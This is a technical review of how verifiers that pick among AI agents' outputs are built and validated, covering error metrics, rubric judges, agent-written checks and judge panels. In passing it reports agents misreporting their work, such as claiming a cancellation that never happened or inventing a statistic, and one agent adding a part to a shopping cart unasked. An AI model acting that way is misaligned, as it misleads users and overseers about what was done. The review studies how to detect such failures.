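# Validating verifiers that choose among AI agents' outputs

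## What verifiers and selectors do, and how their errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages, and reading the results before it continues. Because the model samples its output at random, the same agent often succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next. Developers therefore run the agent several times and keep one result. To choose that result, they need a verifier, which is a program or model that judges whether an attempt succeeded.

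For example, a coding agent might write five patches for one bug, of which only patches 2 and 5 fix it. A second language model, which doesn't know which patches work, reads each one, runs the available tests, and scores patches 1 to 5 at 0.35, 0.80, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.70. Patch 3 has the highest score, so it goes into the software and the bug remains.

Each patch is a candidate, meaning one attempt at the task. A candidate consists of the final output and, where a record exists, the trajectory, which is the sequence of messages, actions and observations that the agent produced. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a trajectory into steps of one thought, one action and one observation, and some of the runs collected for the paper last 200 steps. The agent that wrote the patches is the generator, and the model that scored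 them is the verifier. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function from a goal and a trajectory to a score, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1.

A selector is the verifier together with the rule that turns its scores into one chosen candidate. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) represents selection as a single mapping from a candidate set to an answer, which is compact but does not show the rule. Changing the rule can change which candidate is chosen. With the same five scores, "keep the first patch that scores above 0.5" would have returned patch 2 and fixed the bug.

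### Accepting, ranking and estimating

People use verifiers to accept or reject a single candidate, to rank several, and to estimate how good an agent is. Evidence that a verifier does one of these well doesn't show that it does the others well, though people often cite it as if it did.

With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier in the example accepts patches 2, 3 and 5 and rejects patches 1 and 4. Four of its five verdicts are right, but it failed as a ranker because it gave its highest score to a wrong patch. A verifier that gave 0.92 to every correct patch and 0.91 to every wrong one would rank perfectly, but it would be useless for accepting and rejecting until somebody found a threshold that separated the two scores. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use "verification" only for accepting or rejecting each candidate independently,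 though they acknowledge that other authors also call rankers verifiers. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that scoring patches one by one takes little compute and runs in parallel but needs scores that hold on an absolute scale. Comparing patches with each other removes that need but takes more verifier calls.

An estimated success rate depends only on how many outputs the verifier accepts. The verifier in the example accepted three patches of five, which suggests a 60% success rate when the true one is 40%. If it had wrongly rejected as many patches as it wrongly accepted, the estimate would have been exactly right, however poor the individual verdicts. Usually the errors do not cancel. Rosset and colleagues scored 594 runs of Fara-7B, a small web-browsing agent, on the WebVoyager benchmark. The agent's success rate was 74.6% according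 to the benchmark's own verifier and 37.9% according to their Universal Verifier, which scores runs against a checklist and the screenshots.

### Rules for choosing one candidate

Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time and keeps the first that the verifier accepts. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that the chance of a correct result equals the verifier's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. In practice, the number of draws must be capped. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) allowed ten draws and kept the last candidate if the verifier accepted none, so some of their final answers were candidates the verifier had rejected.

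Best-of-N draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In a typical use, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) scores 16 patches from 0 to 1 for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with hidden tests. Best-of-N needs no threshold, and it returns a candidate even when all N are bad.

Majority voting picks the answer that appears most often among the candidates. This works well for arithmetic, where it is easy to tell whether two runs reached the same answer, but less well for patches, because two patches can fix the same bug with different code. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) partly addresses this by merging exact duplicates and counting how many candidates support each version. In the example, the vote would have picked the correct patch if patches 2 and 5 were the same edit and the three failed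 patches all differed, but a wrong one if the three failed patches were the same edit.

Pass@N is a measurement and chooses nothing. It is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct, and so the result that a perfect selector would reach. If each candidate for a task is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of five candidates has an independent probability p = 0.3 of being correct, the probability that at least one is correct (pass@5) is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. This figure holds for a single task. Over a mixture of easy and hard tasks with the same average p, pass@5 is lower, because extra attempts add little on tasks where the first would have succeeded anyway or where all of them fail. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) fixes a pool of eight patches per task, runs the hidden tests only afterwards,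 and reports the result as the pool's coverage, and it warns that nobody could deploy this as a selection rule.

Real selectors score between a random pick and pass@N. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one patch from each of three models on SWE-bench Verified. The three models averaged 76.1%, a perfect choice among their patches would have solved 84.4%, and the verifier's choices solved 78.2%. The verifier thus achieved a quarter of the possible gain over the average. Always using the best model's patch, which requires no verifier, would have scored only 1.4 points lower.

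### One table of verdicts

A tester counts a verifier's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts treated as correct. These labels come from people, trusted tests or knowledge of how the candidates were constructed, and they can be wrong. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates and 300 are correct. Its base accuracy, the share of its candidates that are correct before any selection, is 30%. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 10% of the wrong ones.

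| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 270 true positives (TP) | 70 false positives (FP) | 340 |
| Verifier rejects | 30 false negatives (FN) | 630 true negatives (TN) | 660 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Acceptance is the positive verdict, so a false positive is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. The verifier accepts 270 of the 300 correct candidates, a true positive rate of 0.90, and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 0.10. *FinVerify* (2026), a paper on checking financial agents, uses the plainer names "true accept", "false accept", "true reject" and "false reject".

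*FinVerify* also has a fifth outcome, abstention, which it leaves out of accuracy and reports separately as coverage. This is needed because a verifier can raise its accuracy by declining the hard cases. In the ScienceBoard environment, the verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer, decided only 70% of the runs. It was right on 91.6% of those, but its accuracy over all runs was 86.4%.

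Five summary measures follow from the table of 1,000. The last column gives their values for a verifier that rejects everything.

| Measure | In words | Formula | This verifier | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the label | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Precision | Share of accepted candidates that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.79 | undefined |
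| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.77 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | Correlation between verdicts and labels, both coded 0 or 1 | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.77 | undefined, by convention 0 |

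In the formula for kappa, p_o is the observed agreement, here 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected if the verifier assigned its 340 acceptances and 660 rejections at random. A candidate would then be both correct and accepted with probability 0.34 × 0.30, and both wrong and rejected with probability 0.66 × 0.70, so p_e is 0.564. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), or about 0.77. The Matthews correlation is 168,000 divided by about 217,081, also about 0.77. The two values are close here because the verifier accepts nearly as many candidates as there are correct ones.

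The verifier that rejects everything is 70% accurate because 70% of the candidates are wrong. Its expected chance agreement is also 0.70, so its kappa is zero. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks. In one batch, written by GPT-6-astra under four settings, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every candidate, good or bad. The paper's headline score rescales balanced accuracy to the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 100, in percentage points. A verifier that gives every candidate the same verdict scores 0, and the verifier in the table scores 80.

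Plain accuracy can mislead even when the verifier does look at the candidates. On ScienceBoard, *VeriCUA* reports that a judge built on a vision-language model had 71.6% accuracy but 42.9% precision, so more than half of the runs it accepted had failed. The published rates imply that only about 24% of all runs had succeeded, so a judge that rejected every run would have been more accurate, at about 76%. Accuracy also depends on the generator. *CLUE* (2025) found that a language-model judge that often accepted wrong answers looked more accurate on the output of the better of two generators, simply because that generator gave it fewer wrong answers to accept.

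Precision also depends on the share of candidates that are correct. If the verifier from the table judges 1,000 candidates from a weaker generator, only 100 of them correct, and its true and false positive rates stay the same, it accepts 90 correct candidates and 90 wrong ones. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are still 0.90, but precision drops to 0.50 and kappa to 0.59. Lu and colleagues therefore treat precision as a property of the generator and verifier together, and say that the true and false positive rates describe the verifier in isolation. The claim about the two rates is a little too strong, because a false positive rate always depends on the population of candidates. Their formulas average over one generator's answers, and in their experiments strong solvers accepted more wrong answers when the answers came from themselves or a related model.

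### Moving the threshold

A verifier that gives scores has a different table for every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that nothing passes and both rates are 0, to the top right, where everything passes and both rates are 1. Scores unrelated to correctness follow the diagonal between those corners, and the further the curve rises above the diagonal, the better the scores separate correct candidates from wrong ones. The verifier in the table is a single point on such a curve, with a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.90.

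Suppose a stricter threshold on the same scores accepts 60% of the correct candidates and 2% of the wrong ones, giving 180 true positives and 14 false positives. Precision rises from 0.79 to 0.93, but accuracy falls to 0.87, balanced accuracy to 0.79 and kappa to about 0.65. Someone running rejection sampling with enough compute for extra draws would want this threshold, even though someone tuning the verifier for kappa would reject it.

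### When the "positive" is a defect

Many authors treat finding a fault as the positive verdict, which swaps the names of the two errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models to check economic theory, calls a spurious objection a false positive and a missed error a false negative, and warns that the false negative is more dangerous. When acceptance is the positive verdict, a missed error is a false positive. Rahman and colleagues likewise score their judges on detecting failed runs, so their "precision" is the share of flagged runs that really failed. For the verifier in the table of 1,000, that would be 630/660, or 0.95, while the precision of its acceptances is 0.79.

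Papers also use different denominators. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests programs that scan code for bugs, the "FP rate" is the fraction of sampled warnings that are wrong. On the table of 1,000 this would be 30/660, under 5%. Rosset and colleagues mostly use "false positive rate" in the standard sense. In one place, however, they judge 8 of 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had labelled successful to be failures, and report a false positive rate of 0.27. The denominator there is the accepted runs, so the figure is one minus precision. The same calculation on the table gives 70/340, or 21%, while the standard false positive rate is 10%.

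Some measures stay the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports one of them, the detection rate on runs with a planted fault minus the false-alarm rate on clean copies. For the verifier in the table, this is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, which equals the rescaled balanced accuracy of Yin and colleagues. Accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation also stay the same. Precision changes, so anyone who takes it from a paper first has to check which class the paper counted as positive.

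### What it means to validate a verifier

The *AI Risk Management Framework* from NIST, the US standards agency, follows the quality standard ISO 9000:2015 in defining validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that something meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Validating a verifier therefore means producing evidence that people can rely on its verdicts for a stated use. The statement of use has to name the job (accepting, ranking or estimating), the kind of tasks and generator, and the errors the user can tolerate. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, asks for automated scoring to be checked against human judgements on a representative sample. For a selector, that sample should be drawn from the candidates it will have to choose among.

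A claim that a verifier is valid has to specify its use, because the same error rates can be good for one purpose and poor for another. Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on 140 human-labelled runs of Fara-7B and found that it accepted 1% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes. Those rates are very good for picking out runs that can be trusted, provided there are enough runs to spare, but poor for measuring how often the agent succeeds. The published rates imply that people judged just under 60% of the runs successful, while the verifier accepted about 40%. The verifier's success rate of 37.9% for the same agent on WebVoyager is probably also too low because it rejects so many successes, though the benchmark's own figure of 74.6% may be even further from the truth.

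## How verifiers for agent outputs are built

The main types of verifier are executable tests and state checks, proof checkers, language models that judge against written criteria, trained scorers, and agents that gather evidence before they judge. A verifier can judge only what it can observe. Tests show how a program behaves only on the inputs the test writers chose. A trajectory shows the agent's actions and its own account of its work, which may be inaccurate. Because each type of verifier misses different things, each tends towards a different kind of error.

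### Executable tests and state checks

An executable test runs the candidate, or runs commands on what it left behind, and compares the results with expected ones. A state check compares the environment with the state a correct run should have produced. In τ²-bench, agents handle customer requests at an airline or a bank, and the official verifier can compare the final database with the one a reference solution produces. Both kinds of check take little compute, nearly always give the same verdict when repeated, and are unaffected by persuasive wording. However, they miss any fault that nobody wrote a check for.

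Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, ran solutions with known flaws through several official verifiers. On 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one solution with a step missing or an argument slightly wrong. DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, has checks its developers wrote by hand, yet on 36 of 106 tasks, at least one patch with a whole block of changes removed still earned full marks.

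Programs that compare an answer with an answer key usually err the other way, by rejecting correct answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors, most of them from work on training. Rule-based checkers for mathematics reached a precision of at least 0.99 but accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, sometimes because "0.5" did not match "1/2". Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker accepts too much or too little depends on what it compares and who wrote it. Test suites tend to accept too much, but in one of the surveyed studies, 61.9% of the repaired tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch.

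### Having an agent write the verifier

Most tasks people give to agents come without tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a coding agent write a verifier from the task statement and the starting environment, before any candidate exists. The agent gets no reference solution or labels. To help it write the verifier, they add a set of instructions and materials called Veritas to OpenCode, an existing coding agent.

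The instructions open with a list of the evidence the verifier will receive when it runs. The agent needs this list because it writes the verifier inside a live environment that the verifier may never see. For a τ²-bench task, the list contains the conversation and the database before and after it. For a command-line task, it contains only the final files. Every check must use evidence on the list. If none of that evidence could show whether a requirement was met, the agent must declare the requirement unchecked and may not invent a substitute.

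Recorded state also takes precedence over anything in the conversation, since an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. In one banking task, a correct run verifies the customer's identity and logs the verification. Zhang and colleagues removed the logging step from a successful run but kept the exchange in which the customer gives a date of birth. The verifier from plain OpenCode found the date of birth and accepted the run. The verifier from Veritas looked for a new verification record in the database, found none, and rejected the run.

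Task statements leave out some requirements because they are company policy or professional custom. For these, Veritas includes a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. The agent consults it when the evidence includes the trajectory. In an airline task, plain Claude Code wrote a verifier that required zero free bags and so rejected a correct booking. With the library, it found a rule that ties the allowance to membership status, and its new verifier accepted the booking. The airline and banking entries come from τ²-bench's own materials, though not from the airline tasks in the evaluation. Part of the gain on that benchmark may therefore come from access to material that the plain agents lacked.

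The last component is a set of nine principles for writing the verifier. The verifier should judge the outcomes the task requires, not implementation details. It must reject a candidate that does nothing or merely claims success, and accept a correct one even if its form is unexpected. Each check should be as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct candidates from incorrect ones. The agent must also deliver a file that loads.

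These principles are illustrated by a scientific task that asked for a program to locate damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment included a placeholder program that always gives the plate's centre as its answer. Plain OpenCode's verifier checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three known points and required an answer within 3 cm of each.

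Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven plain coding agents, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. The scores below are Cohen's kappa against official verdicts that they first screened for defects. They counted a missing verdict as wrong.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Veritas | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Claude Code | pi | Terminus 2 | Hermes | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (58) | 0.787 | 0.688 | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.238 | 0.185 | 0.287 | 0.164 |
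| SWE-bench Verified (138) | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.518 | 0.503 | 0.396 |
| Terminal-Bench (33) | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.336 | 0.238 | 0.048 | −0.043 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| TB-Science (39) | 0.548 | 0.351 | 0.474 | 0.144 | −0.201 | 0.165 | 0.023 | 0.084 |

Veritas leads the strongest plain agent by between 0.03 and 0.08 on all four benchmarks. Any one of these leads could be chance, because each configuration ran once and two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083. The consistent lead across all four is better evidence, particularly as the two terminal benchmarks weren't used in designing Veritas. The advantage also held with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.6-sol, however, plain Codex CLI did better on all three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

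The low scores on Terminal-Bench partly reflect missing verifiers. Verifiers from pi were the most accurate when they ran, but 67 of 189 candidates got no verdict. The verifiers that do exist are mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas verifiers rejected 97% of the runs that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. This is a serious weakness for choosing among candidates, because a verifier that adds a requirement the task never imposed may reject every correct attempt, however many the generator makes. Giving the agent more information can make the problem worse. When Zhang and colleagues kept the evidence list and the rule library but removed the authoring principles, kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.250, far below plain OpenCode, because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

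### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Its verdict is as close to certain as any verifier's, but it applies to a formal statement that somebody had to translate from ordinary mathematics or from a description of what a program should do. If a faulty translation assumes a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion about that number is provable because no such number exists, and the proof provides no information about the original problem.

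Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proved. Some of the benchmarks' formal statements were vacuous, which leads to false positives, and others were impossible to prove, which leads to false negatives. A system in their survey that has a model translate answers into formal statements before proving them had a precision of 84.5%. Many agent tasks, such as booking a flight, have no useful formal statement.

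### Language-model judges

A language model can judge anything that fits in its prompt, including work that nobody could write a test for, but it tends to accept too much. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one language-model verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some language-model judges are not too lenient, and a judge's strictness depends on its model and prompt.

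Judges are also inconsistent. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one model judge for all 500 tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave this judge the same input twice, with random sampling turned off, and its verdict changed on 72 tasks. Its prompt allows numbers to be up to 5% off, but the judge rejected values 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values 6% off on 40.

A judge's verdict on a long computer-use run depends heavily on which evidence it receives. The WebVoyager verifier gives a model the agent's final answer and the screenshots, keeping only the last 30 or so if there are too many, but leaves out most of the action history. WebJudge supplies the full action history and the screenshots it scores as most relevant, but leaves out the final answer. Neither has a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task.

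### The Universal Verifier, step by step

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, first has a model write a rubric from the task alone. An early version wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single model call, which produced lenient criteria that matched what the agent had done. The rubric may contain only what the task requires. An early rubric for finding a concert and the artist's songs had demanded ticket details and links that nobody had asked for. Some criteria are conditional, because the requirements of a task such as "buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none" depend on what the shop stocks.

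The criteria must also be independent, so that an agent loses points only once for each mistake. For example, one agent had to find the person with the longest surname among the members of two bands and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but it did not lose more points for reporting Timberlake's net worth.

Next, a model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the verifier keeps the few most relevant for each criterion. The judge can then receive a decisive screenshot from the middle of a long run without hundreds of irrelevant ones. The model extracts the evidence from the selected screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply, and corrects any false assumptions in the rubric.

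The verifier scores the rubric twice, first using only the agent's actions and then with the screenshots, which override the agent's own claims. A mismatch between the two scores can reveal that the agent made something up. For example, one agent reported that a method improved a score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%.

A separate pass then checks for side effects, since no rubric can list every way an agent could do harm. For example, an agent asked to compare delivery options for a car part also added the part to the shopping cart.

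The verifier reports process and outcome separately. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that applied. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. Someone choosing an output to use mainly needs the outcome. A last step locates and classifies the failures. All of this takes about 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots.

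Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs. Their own staff labelled the 140 runs described earlier, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106.

| Verifier | Model | False positive rate, 140 runs | False negative rate, 140 runs | False positive rate, 106 runs | False negative rate, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
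| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

In their original form, WebVoyager accepted at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%, while the Universal Verifier accepted 1% on the first set and 8% on the second. Rosset and colleagues credit the design more than the model, but the table only partly supports this. Giving WebVoyager the newer model removed about four-fifths of the difference in false positive rate between it and the Universal Verifier on the first set, and about three-fifths on the second. The design seems to account for the rest, and on the first set it also led the verifier to reject fewer correct runs. The 8% is probably the better guide to new tasks, because the designer had used the 140 runs in the first set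 to improve the verifier.

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether a coding agent could have designed the verifier. The human designer ran 32 experiments over three weeks and reached a kappa of about 0.7 on the 140 runs. They then deleted all of the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts and had Claude Code rewrite them, undoing any change that raised the false positive rate. The agent's verifier levelled off at a kappa of around 0.55 in about a day. They describe this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, although the ratio of the two kappas is nearer 80%. The agent started with the code and the design principles that the human had worked out, so it didn't design the verifier from scratch.

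The agent's edits were mostly small, such as tightening the wording after a particular failure. The human had drawn general rules from the failures, such as separating nitpicks from critical errors. When the agent started from the human's finished prompts, it beat the human's best result. However, identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, so small gains on this set are hard to tell from noise.

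### Agents that investigate before ruling

The Universal Verifier works from a finished recording, while an investigating verifier can gather the evidence it needs. The verifier in *VeriCUA* starts after the attempt has ended. It explores the application or the recording, writes a rubric, and then chooses its own checks, such as enlarging part of a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. Each result helps it choose the next check.

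One verifier's rules separate attested evidence, which shows the state of the task, from asserted evidence, which records only what the agent intended or claimed. For example, a file read is attested, while the agent's message that it has finished is asserted. A requirement counts as met only with attested support, and as unmet only when two separate checks refute it. Otherwise it stays unknown. The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet.

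If some requirements remain unknown and none is unmet, the evidence supports neither verdict. For example, if the task was to save an edited note, a screenshot of the edited text doesn't show whether the note was saved. Accepting the output could put an unsupported label into a training set. With access to the live machine, VeriCUA can read the file, and it abstains if the requirement is still unknown. With only a recording, it may have nothing more to inspect. In the published tests it still had to give a verdict on these recordings, so it fell back on a quick judgement that a model had made before the investigation. This happened on 23% of the recordings from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, so the published accuracy on recordings includes verdicts that VeriCUA's own rules of evidence don't support.

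On live machines, VeriCUA accepted 7.7% of failed runs in AndroidWorld, 13.9% in OSWorld and 5.4% in ScienceBoard. A single-pass judge using the same model accepted 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8%. Abstaining accounts for some of this improvement, because the tests counted every abstention as a rejection. VeriCUA's investigation also helps. On AndroidWorld, adding file and database checks to visual inspection let it decide more runs without accepting more failures.

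The two systems write the rubric at different times. Rosset and colleagues have it written without access to the agent's run, to prevent lenient criteria. VeriCUA writes it after examining the run, because the instruction may leave out necessary details, for example where an application stores a note the agent was told to save. To prevent leniency, VeriCUA requires every mandatory criterion to follow from the instruction. Neither group has compared the two approaches, so it isn't clear how well that safeguard works.

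### Trained scorers, and judging one step at a time

Developers can also train a model on labelled examples to score each candidate. These scorers, often called reward models, can be small and need little compute, and their graded scores suit ranking. Their errors depend heavily on the training data. Gupta and Joshi describe one for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A scorer that does well in general may not do well on a new task. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used the top reward model from a popular leaderboard to choose among 100 answers per question. Its choices were correct 72.7% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for majority voting, which needs no verifier.

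A trained scorer can also be fast enough to use during a run. A step-level verifier compares several possible next actions before the agent carries one out, whereas a verifier of whole attempts picks from several completed runs. The step-level verifier can prevent a mistake instead of discarding the run that contains it, and the agent doesn't have to finish every alternative. However, it has to predict what an action will lead to, while a verifier of whole attempts can examine the result.

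In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to score a coding agent's proposed actions. To make the training data, they tried out alternative actions from 6,000 points in successful runs and had GPT-5.6 grade them with the results in view. The agent carries out its proposed action if the model's score is high enough. Otherwise, it proposes alternatives and carries out the one with the highest score.

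| Agent and method, on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks solved | Cost relative to one plain run |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, no verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, SWE-VERIFIER | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, judge picks one of three whole attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, perfect choice among three whole attempts | 82.2% | 3.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no verifier | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-VERIFIER | 74.3% | 1.13 |
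| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge picks one of three whole attempts | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, perfect choice among three whole attempts | 80.6% | 3.00 |

SWE-VERIFIER costs little because it called for alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps, although the cost figures treat running the small model as free. The gains are modest, given that results vary by about one percentage point. Training may have contributed less than the method, since the same small model without any training raised MiniMax-M2.7 to 76.9%. The rows for a perfect choice show that a verifier able to pick the right whole attempt would gain much more.

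### Judges from the same family

Developers often use one model as both generator and verifier because they already have it. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, and compared models judging their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families. They measured verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's base accuracy. The verifier in the table of 1,000 candidates has a precision of 0.79, and the generator's base accuracy is 0.30, so the gain is 0.49.

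Verification generally helped least when models judged their own answers and most when they judged answers from other model families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose answers more closely resembled their own. Training for reasoning widened the difference by making two families of Qwen models better judges of other families but more likely to accept their own mistakes. This may be partly because newer models already check their work as they answer, which leaves less for a second check by the same model to find. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

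These were single answers from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and there is less evidence from agents. When Zou and colleagues had each agent's own model choose among its possible actions at every step, the share of tasks solved barely changed and the cost more than tripled. But using the agent's own model to pick among whole attempts improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's result by 1.7 points. A judge from another model family is a sensible default for agents, though these studies haven't shown that it is always better.

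### Combining judges

One response to an unreliable judge is to combine several. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. The simplest method, averaging the scores, weights poor and good verifiers equally. Weaver instead turns each score into a yes-or-no verdict and estimates each verifier's accuracy, mostly without labels.

It does so by looking at how often pairs of verifiers agree. Let π be the generator's base accuracy, and let verifier i accept a share aᵢ of correct candidates and bᵢ of wrong ones. If verifiers i and j make their errors independently, then

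P(both accept) = π aᵢ aⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢ bⱼ

Weaver can count the left side without knowing which candidates are correct, and it gets π from a labelled set of 1% of the questions. Many pairs give enough equations to estimate every a and b. Weaver then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each candidate is correct given all the verdicts, and picks the candidate with the highest probability.

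With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% over the four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. A plain average of ten leading reward models scored 69.1%, and choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have scored 91.9%. Weaver's weak point is that it assumes verifiers make errors independently. If two verifiers make the same mistakes, they agree often, and the equations can overestimate their accuracy as a result.

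Language-model judges do share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

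n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of language questions and a set of paired responses, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but identifying that judge requires labeled data. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

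Some of these questions divide people too, so part of the "error" may be reasonable disagreement. Disagreement can't explain all of it, because the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on the paired responses, which have fixed correct answers. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Each of the three most correlated pairs had judges from different families, and a panel with one judge per family was worth 1.9 votes. These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who studied the similarity between a judge and a generator. A judge from another family may be less lenient towards the generator and still share errors with the other judges.

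Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes, including one that, much like Weaver, estimates each judge's accuracy without labels. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Weaver gained much more, probably because its verifiers varied more in quality. Its best and worst verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they chose a correct answer, so identifying the good ones helped a lot. Kohli's nine judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%, so weighting them could add little. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also saw smaller returns as they added verifiers, which they attributed to the verifiers making the same errors on hard questions.

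None of these panels judged agents' work, where verifiers can differ in the evidence they examine as well as in the model they use. *VeriCUA* includes a small test of varying the evidence on AndroidWorld, with the same model throughout. The original passes read files and other stored state. Adding one pass that looked at screenshots and images improved agreement with the benchmark's verdicts more than running the same number of passes all of the original kind.

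## How verifier errors limit the quality of the chosen output

When a selector keeps the first candidate that its verifier accepts, how often the result is correct on a given task depends only on the generator's base accuracy p, the verifier's true positive rate T and its false positive rate F.

### Accuracy and cost of rejection sampling

On each draw, the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability Tp and a wrong one with probability F(1 − p). A rejection only leads to another draw. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the accepted candidate is correct is

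accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

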